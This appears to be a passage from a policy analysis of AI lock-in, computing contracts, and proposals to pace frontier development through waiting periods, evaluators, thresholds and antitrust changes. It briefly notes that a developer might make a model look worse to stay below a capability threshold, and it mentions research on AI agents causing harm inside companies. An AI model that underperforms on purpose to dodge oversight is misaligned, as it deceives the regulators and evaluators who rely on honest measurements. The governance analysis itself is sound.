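Lock-in is easier to measure in Anthropic's contracts for computing power, but published totals vary because they count different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) carries a Reuters account of a September draft of the prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains why that draft's total isn't directly comparable with a later MarketWatch estimate. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describe Anthropic's amended filings, which give the fullest totals.

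| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Expected spending with six partners over a decade |
| $266 billion | Grandhi, early November | Fixed or minimum purchases, but not $321 billion of leases that hadn't begun |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch, October 26 | Commitments and possible further spending |
| $895.4 billion | Filing of November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases |
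| $900.9 billion | Filing of November 10 | The same, updated |

Lock-in depends on how much Anthropic would still owe if it stopped using the computers. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors, reports that about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total covers deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions. That leaves roughly $682 billion. National Law Review points out that the November 2 total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic might pay under deals with no fixed amount.

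Lock-in depends more on a contract's terms than on its headline value. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that it must pay any shortfall. If it used only $80 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $30 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times (2026). The September draft described an earlier, smaller version of this deal as largely cancellable with 90 days' notice. If that still applies, Anthropic could leave for about $9 billion, or three months' payments.

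Fixed contracts make caution more expensive. A developer that pays only for what it uses saves money on computing when it postpones a training run. Under a contract like Amazon's, it pays even if chips sit idle. Amazon has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, but only as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

Short computing contracts would make it easier for developers to stop, but they are expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic said these commitments cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and the spending was a main reason the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Competition therefore rewards developers for signing long contracts, which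 make it harder to stop.

The pressure will probably grow. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. It expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after that first year. At the end of 2025, its non-cancellable computing commitments were $54.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals would cost $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. At its October pace of $81 billion a year, the ratio would be about 1.3, so this measure can go out of date within months.

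Anthropic can afford to be careful for now. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and expected about $84.6 billion more from its share sale and a private placement, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Together these would cover three years of payments at the first year's rate, ignoring all its other costs and all its revenue. Anthropic also doesn't have to use its chips to train new models. Serving customers took less than a third of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, and the company says customers want more than it can supply. If it paused training, it could sell them much of the computing power that training uses.

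Anthropic has also turned away revenue since signing many of these contracts. It estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in $1.7–2.3 billion, or 5–7% of its revenue, between January and September, before it cut them off in August, according to Grandhi. A board member should ask whether the company would still turn away such customers if it were struggling to pay for its computers.

These contracts clearly meet the switching-cost test. Their cause is less like Arthur's chance events, because Anthropic signed them deliberately, expecting a shortage. They lock in large-scale computing and a need for revenue, and that need will tend to preserve unsafe practices if safer ones sell less. But a developer could use the same chips for safety research at no extra cost under the contracts.

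### The way developers build models

Most frontier models use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Neural networks made slow progress for decades until researchers found that chips designed for video games ran them well, which is the sort of early accident that lock-in requires.

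Switching would be expensive because engineers' skills, software and data centres all suit the present method. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it depends less on any one chip maker, but all these chips are good at the same kind of calculation. We still lack evidence of a better alternative because, as with the reactors Cowan studied, nobody has spent enough on a rival method to show that it would be as capable and easier to control.

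Liebowitz and Margolis's argument suggests that companies are more likely to abandon an inefficient method than a dangerous one. A developer could pay for the early development of a cheaper method and recover the money from customers, but it couldn't charge outsiders for a method whose main advantage was that it protected them.

Some technical lock-in would be useful. When auditors and developers build their monitoring around models' readable reasoning, it becomes harder to switch to a compressed form. A new method could also make years of safety research less useful, even if the method were safer in the long run.

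### Who controls the developers

Control of a company can be as durable as any contract. According to The New Republic, Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of ordinary votes, and Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.4% of the votes at Meta with 13.4% of the economic ownership. Early decisions gave the founders this power at both companies, and public shareholders can't vote them out. It is easier to show that the founders have this control than that someone else would run either company more safely.

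A company's safety practices can change even when the same people stay in control. The same founders led Anthropic when it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind and when it weakened that promise in February 2026. Their voting power will preserve safe practice only while they want it and think the company can sustain it. An investor should record a company's safety decisions separately from its voting rules.

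### Governments and stock markets

AI stocks have accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic. If that index of large American companies rose by 12% in a year, AI's share of the gain would be about 9 percentage points. A rule that lowered AI share prices would therefore hurt many people through their pensions, including people who don't use AI. The figure doesn't mean that AI companies make up three quarters of the index, or that all those gains would vanish if development slowed.

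Electricity can create a similar dependence in one region. If a utility builds new lines for a data centre that later closes, its other customers may have to pay for them. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but it is still deciding how to handle space it leases in existing data centres. A town loses less by refusing or closing a data centre when the developer pays more of the cost.

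Governments still have some freedom to act. The New Republic reports that local ballot measures limiting data-centre development have been a resounding success. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it doesn't depend heavily on any one developer. Replacing the whole industry would be much harder. To measure how much a government depends on the industry, a legislator could ask each agency which services would stop if its AI supplier withdrew a model for a month, and ask the treasury how much tax revenue depends on AI companies and their shares.

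Economic dependence on AI mostly protects the industry's rapid growth, so limits on speed would meet more resistance than audits or incident reports. This dependence could also make governments more careful, because an accident that discredited the industry would damage the pensions and tax revenue that rely on it. Whether officials act before an accident depends on how seriously they take the risk.

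### Rules can be locked in too

A sensible AI law could outlive its purpose, as the rule in the coal wagon example did. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model as dangerous as one at the threshold would need only an eighth of the computing, and the law wouldn't cover it. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates each year, but legislators have to pass them.

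Audit rules could become hard to change. If a law names particular tests, auditors will train staff to run them, and developers will design their models to pass them. Both would then have a reason to oppose a better test. A law is less likely to lock in a weak test if it requires auditors to look for serious risks but lets them update their methods.

Differences between rules can also persist. North American railways used six widely adopted track gauges by the 1870s, according to Puffert, but converted fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made a common gauge valuable. Spain kept a different gauge from France, and by the time connecting the two networks became more valuable, conversion would have cost an estimated $5 billion. States and countries that want comparable AI audits would therefore find it cheaper to agree on a format before thousands of companies build systems around different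 ones.

This kind of lock-in can preserve safe practices. If insurers, customers and regulators all rely on a yearly audit, a developer that stops the audits has to explain itself to all of them. A new government would also find it harder to abolish an audit requirement that they rely on than one that nobody uses.

### When to act

The British researcher David Collingridge described the main problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

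Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of proving harmful, and a rule to prevent the harm would cost 1 now but 10 once everyone depends on the technology. Waiting would cost 3 on average, so acting now is better if the early rule is sure to work. If the early rule has only a one-in-three chance of working, acting now also costs 3 on average, because the legislature pays 1 for the rule and still has a 20% chance of having to pay 10 later.

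A third choice is to spend a little now to make later changes cheaper. If spending 0.5 now reduced the later cost from 10 to 4, the average total would be 1.7. An early rule would need to work more than 77% of the time to do better. Buyers of computing could pay more for the right to cancel their contracts. A government could fund research on promising technical methods while they are still behind, as Arthur suggests. An audit rule could include a fixed date on which legislators must review it.

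The right time to act therefore differs across the industry. Legislators can wait to intervene in customers' choice of models, since the leading model still changes every few weeks. Computing contracts are more urgent because each new one makes a future slowdown more expensive, and Anthropic alone added hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments in 2026. Faster reporting of accidents and near misses would also help, because people would learn about harm while it was still easy to address.

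Waiting is most dangerous when a choice can't be reversed, such as a developer's decision to publish a model for anyone to download. Any testing that could change that decision has to happen before publication.

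## How to judge proposals to slow the race

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all expressed support for pacing in September 2026, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the problem they still face as a prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain by speeding up while the others held back, even if all would be better off going slower. A proposal to slow the race therefore has to give developers a reason to keep to it.

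### When rivals keep an agreement

Developers compete month after month, so each can respond to a rival's cheating by racing again. Suppose two developers agree to slow down. Each month, a developer earns:

- 3 if both keep the agreement.
- 5 if it cheats and its rival hasn't noticed.
- 1 once the rival has noticed and both are racing.

The rival takes k months to notice. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of earning 1 next month. Money loses little value in a month, so a low δ mostly reflects the chance that the agreement will soon stop mattering, perhaps because one developer has won permanently.

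A developer that keeps the agreement earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A developer that cheats earns 5 for k months and 1 in every month after that, which adds up to

5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, and therefore if

δᵏ ≥ 0.5

| Months until the rival notices | Lowest δ at which the agreement holds | Highest monthly chance of the race ending |
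|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 12 | 0.94 | 6% |

The last column assumes that developers discount the future only because the race might end. The more likely the race is to end soon, the faster detection must be for the same agreement to hold. Google's break-ins of May 2026 took about four months to become public. With detection that slow, the agreement would fail if the monthly chance of the race ending rose above 16%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers are likewise more tempted to break away when their systems stay hidden for longer.

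Inspectors can deter cheating without catching all of it. If δ is 0.8, a one-in-four chance of discovering the cheating each month is just enough to deter it. A fine can also make up for slow detection. At the same δ, cheating is profitable if detection takes four months, but a fine of 4.5 on discovery, which is less than the cheater earns in a month, would make it unprofitable.

The example assumes that the cheater loses its advantage once racing resumes. If it kept some of its lead and earned 2 a month instead of 1, δᵏ would have to be at least two thirds to deter cheating. If it earned 3 or more, even the fastest detection wouldn't deter cheating without a fine. Voluntary agreements are therefore weakest where a short lead gives a lasting advantage.

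### What the proposals contain

More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. It urges the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing it was easy because it asks for the means to slow down without committing anyone to use them. But better tools could make detection faster before developers have to rely on it.

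In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards and speed limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Because laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, a developer could still use a dangerous model internally.

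Amodei's November essay asks Congress to turn pacing into law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) lists his five principles, which would apply to companies that develop AI at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess a model's risks before they train it, use it internally or release it, and they publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and audit the companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release.
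3. Independent evaluators work inside each developer.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can block models that reach a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The second principle covers biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Zvi doubts that mandatory tests would change much, since leading developers already test their models before release. The power to act on a bad result is therefore more important than the tests themselves.

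OpenAI's plan would limit how far AI can surpass people, with capability thresholds that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the idea on November 22, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed it in a statement eight days later. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind.

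Pachocki proposed to measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a model that always gives the correct piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. But perplexity also depends on how text is divided into pieces, and developers do this differently. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200, the first might have a perplexity of 16 and the second would then have a perplexity of 4. A single perplexity limit would treat these two models very differently.

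Developers could fix this by measuring prediction per letter on an agreed text, but other problems would remain. Pachocki admits that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer trying to stay below a threshold would also have a reason to make its model look worse.

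Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that countries pair a joint research centre with a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish it themselves, so a similar body for AI would depend on governments to enforce its findings.

| Proposal | Who is bound? | What triggers it? | Who checks? | What happens on a breach? |
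|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | A future decision to slow down | Tools that don't exist yet | Nothing |
| Amodei's first step, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Nothing, since access is continuous | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report it |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Developers at or near the frontier | Training, internal use, release and set capability levels | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Authorities can block the model |
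| OpenAI's thresholds | Developers that agree to them | A model reaches a threshold | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Hassabis's monitoring body | Countries that join | Signs of an unsafe project | International inspectors | Governments would have to act |

Amodei's proposed law is the only proposal that pairs inspection with a penalty, but it is the hardest to adopt because Congress would have to pass it. OpenAI's plan may be quicker to agree on, but a developer couldn't safely rely on it until somebody filled in the last two columns. The two plans could work together, because Amodei's fifth principle would need a common yardstick, and Diario TI reports that he welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards one.

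### What evaluators inside a developer can measure

An *embedded evaluator* is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei wants such evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine its training process as well as its finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have influence because governments can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator without such backing can still help rivals learn of a breach sooner, but only if the developer lets the evaluator tell them.

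OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture would earn $200 million a year from the company it is supposed to evaluate. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's own policy framework of June 2026 calls for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system that assigns evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient.

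METR takes no payment for its work, but developers give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The American Conservative argues that METR isn't fully independent, because it has received money from Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. Such ties would matter less if there were several evaluators with different funders.

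METR's review of Anthropic in late 2026 is the best example so far of what deep access can reveal, because METR could examine data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2025. The review began before the embedded-evaluator programme and is separate from it.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR was confident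 that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power.

Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

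KSL reports that METR, in its review, judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its scaling policy sets for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly crude questions. A developer that writes its own risk report evidently needs someone with access to the same evidence to check it.

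But METR's measurements are too imprecise to verify a modest slowdown. If Anthropic had promised to cut the pace from twice the old rate to 1.5 times, the estimate couldn't show whether the company had kept its promise, because both figures lie within METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

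A waiting period is easier to verify, because an evaluator only has to find out when training finished and when staff began using the model for research. METR's review shows that such dates are available inside the company. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. The public learned of the first model about four months after it finished training, so an annual or even quarterly report might be too slow to sustain an agreement.

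Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a poor one to withhold a verdict on whether the company kept to an agreed wait, since the verdict would give rivals almost no technical help.

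Other developers have also accepted some outside access. For an earlier report on the risk that AI agents cause harm inside a company, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the report. A pacing agreement would need to change this arrangement so that a company couldn't suppress evidence that it broke the agreement.

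### Nuclear inspectors and Boeing's own certifiers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experts from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the heads of the other companies, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums. In 1980, the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Government rules also became stricter after the accident, and every shutdown costs a plant money, so the drop wasn't all due to INPO.

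Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO wrote a severe letter to the board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. This saves the government money and uses engineers who know the aircraft well. But while developing the 737 MAX, Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing made an automatic control system more powerful without properly informing all the FAA officials who needed to know. That system contributed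 to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this certification work reported possible undue pressure.

INPO's inspectors don't work for the plant they inspect, whereas Boeing's certifiers depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. Embedded evaluators could end up like either. A legislator should ask who pays them, who can remove them, and whether a regulator has to respond to their warnings.

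An accident at one AI company could damage the whole industry, and the same kind of shared risk helped INPO in nuclear power. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were regional monopolies that lost little by sharing what they had learned. AI developers would therefore find it hard to trust a rival's inspectors with their training methods, which is an argument for evaluators from outside the industry.

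### What competition law allows

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, even when their motives are good. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to AI. The table extends that analysis to a legal waiting period.

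| What developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Agree on prices or divide up customers | Illegal per se |
| Share incidents, test methods or safety research | Probably lawful, if they don't also share prices or sales plans |
| Test each other's models | Probably lawful, though less certain for unreleased models |
| Agree to pause training or release | Uncertain, because a court could see it as a limit on output |
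| Obey a waiting period set by law | Lawful, because the limit comes from the government |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. A developer can legally slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training, because the law covers agreements between developers. OpenAI's charter promise to help a rival is riskier, because the rival would have to accept the help, which would create an agreement.

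Developers probably couldn't persuade a court to approve a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court said that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable. Developers would need to show that their pause had some benefit for competition, or persuade Congress to change the law.

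Felstead describes several ways to give them more certainty:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already ensures that courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes limits on output, so Felstead proposes an exception for temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger and that the authorities can review.
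- Congress could exempt the sharing of AI safety information, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Much useful cooperation probably doesn't need one, and developers may lawfully lobby together for a speed limit that binds them all. The case for an exemption is strongest for a voluntary pause in an emergency, when Congress would be too slow to impose one. Congress could make the exemption depend on outside verification and withdraw it from companies that also discussed prices. Without verification,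 an exemption would remove the legal risk of cooperating but leave every developer with the same reason to cheat.

### Objections and replies

**The leaders would form a cartel.** The American Conservative argues that pacing would help Anthropic and other large companies by burdening newcomers with rules they can't afford. Some rules could do this, but Amodei's principles cover only developers at or near the frontier. A newcomer well behind the frontier could keep working while the leaders waited, so the rule would help it catch up. A company about to overtake the leaders has more to fear, because a limit that slows every covered developer equally would keep it behind them.

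Higher profits alone don't prove that an agreement harms the public. In Gan's model, the common rule that maximises developers' joint profits also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A better test is whether the agreement limits anything besides dangerous work. Developers that want to slow research don't need to discuss what they charge for existing models.

**Some developers would stay outside an agreement.** In the small race model with three firms and L at zero, each firm puts 40% of its resources into speed, and the winner's system has a 40% chance of failure. If all three agreed to put in only 10%, the risk would fall to 10%. If only two agreed, the third would do best by cutting its share to 29%, because slower rivals are easier to beat. The overall risk would then be 21%.

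A partial agreement therefore achieves more than half of the safety gain. But the outsider would win 59% of the time, and each member would expect to earn 0.18, compared with 0.20 if everyone raced and 0.30 if all three joined the agreement. Members could accept the small loss for the sake of safety, but those that cared only about profit would leave. This supports Amodei's view that the limit should be set by law, at least for developers that a single government can regulate.

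**China would keep racing.** Donald Trump rejected a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay research by less than that, because research would continue with older models. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delayed research by 15 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by 45 days. The wait would apply to every major advance, so these delays could add up.

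Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips, but this makes a joint agreement harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". China would also have to admit inspectors, or accept some other check, before either side could detect cheating quickly. The two countries' new channel for reporting AI incidents doesn't limit how fast either develops AI, but it could give them practice exchanging information that the other side can test.

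**Regulators can be wrong.** Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video tools company, objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but doesn't discuss controlling the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this concern, because a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. An official with the power to block models could likewise use that power against a critic.

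Honest officials would make mistakes too. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 8 of those but also blocks 9 of the 90 safe ones. More than half of the blocks would be mistakes. If wrongly blocking a safe model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 20, the test prevents 160 units of harm and causes 9, so it is well worth having. But if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would prevent 16 units of harm for every 1,000 models and cause about 100.

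Legislators can limit the damage when officials wrongly block or wrongly approve a model. A block could expire after a fixed time unless the agency published its reasons for extending it, and the developer could appeal to a court. For wrongly approved models, Amodei would keep existing liability law, so a developer that failed to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm even if it had followed every rule.
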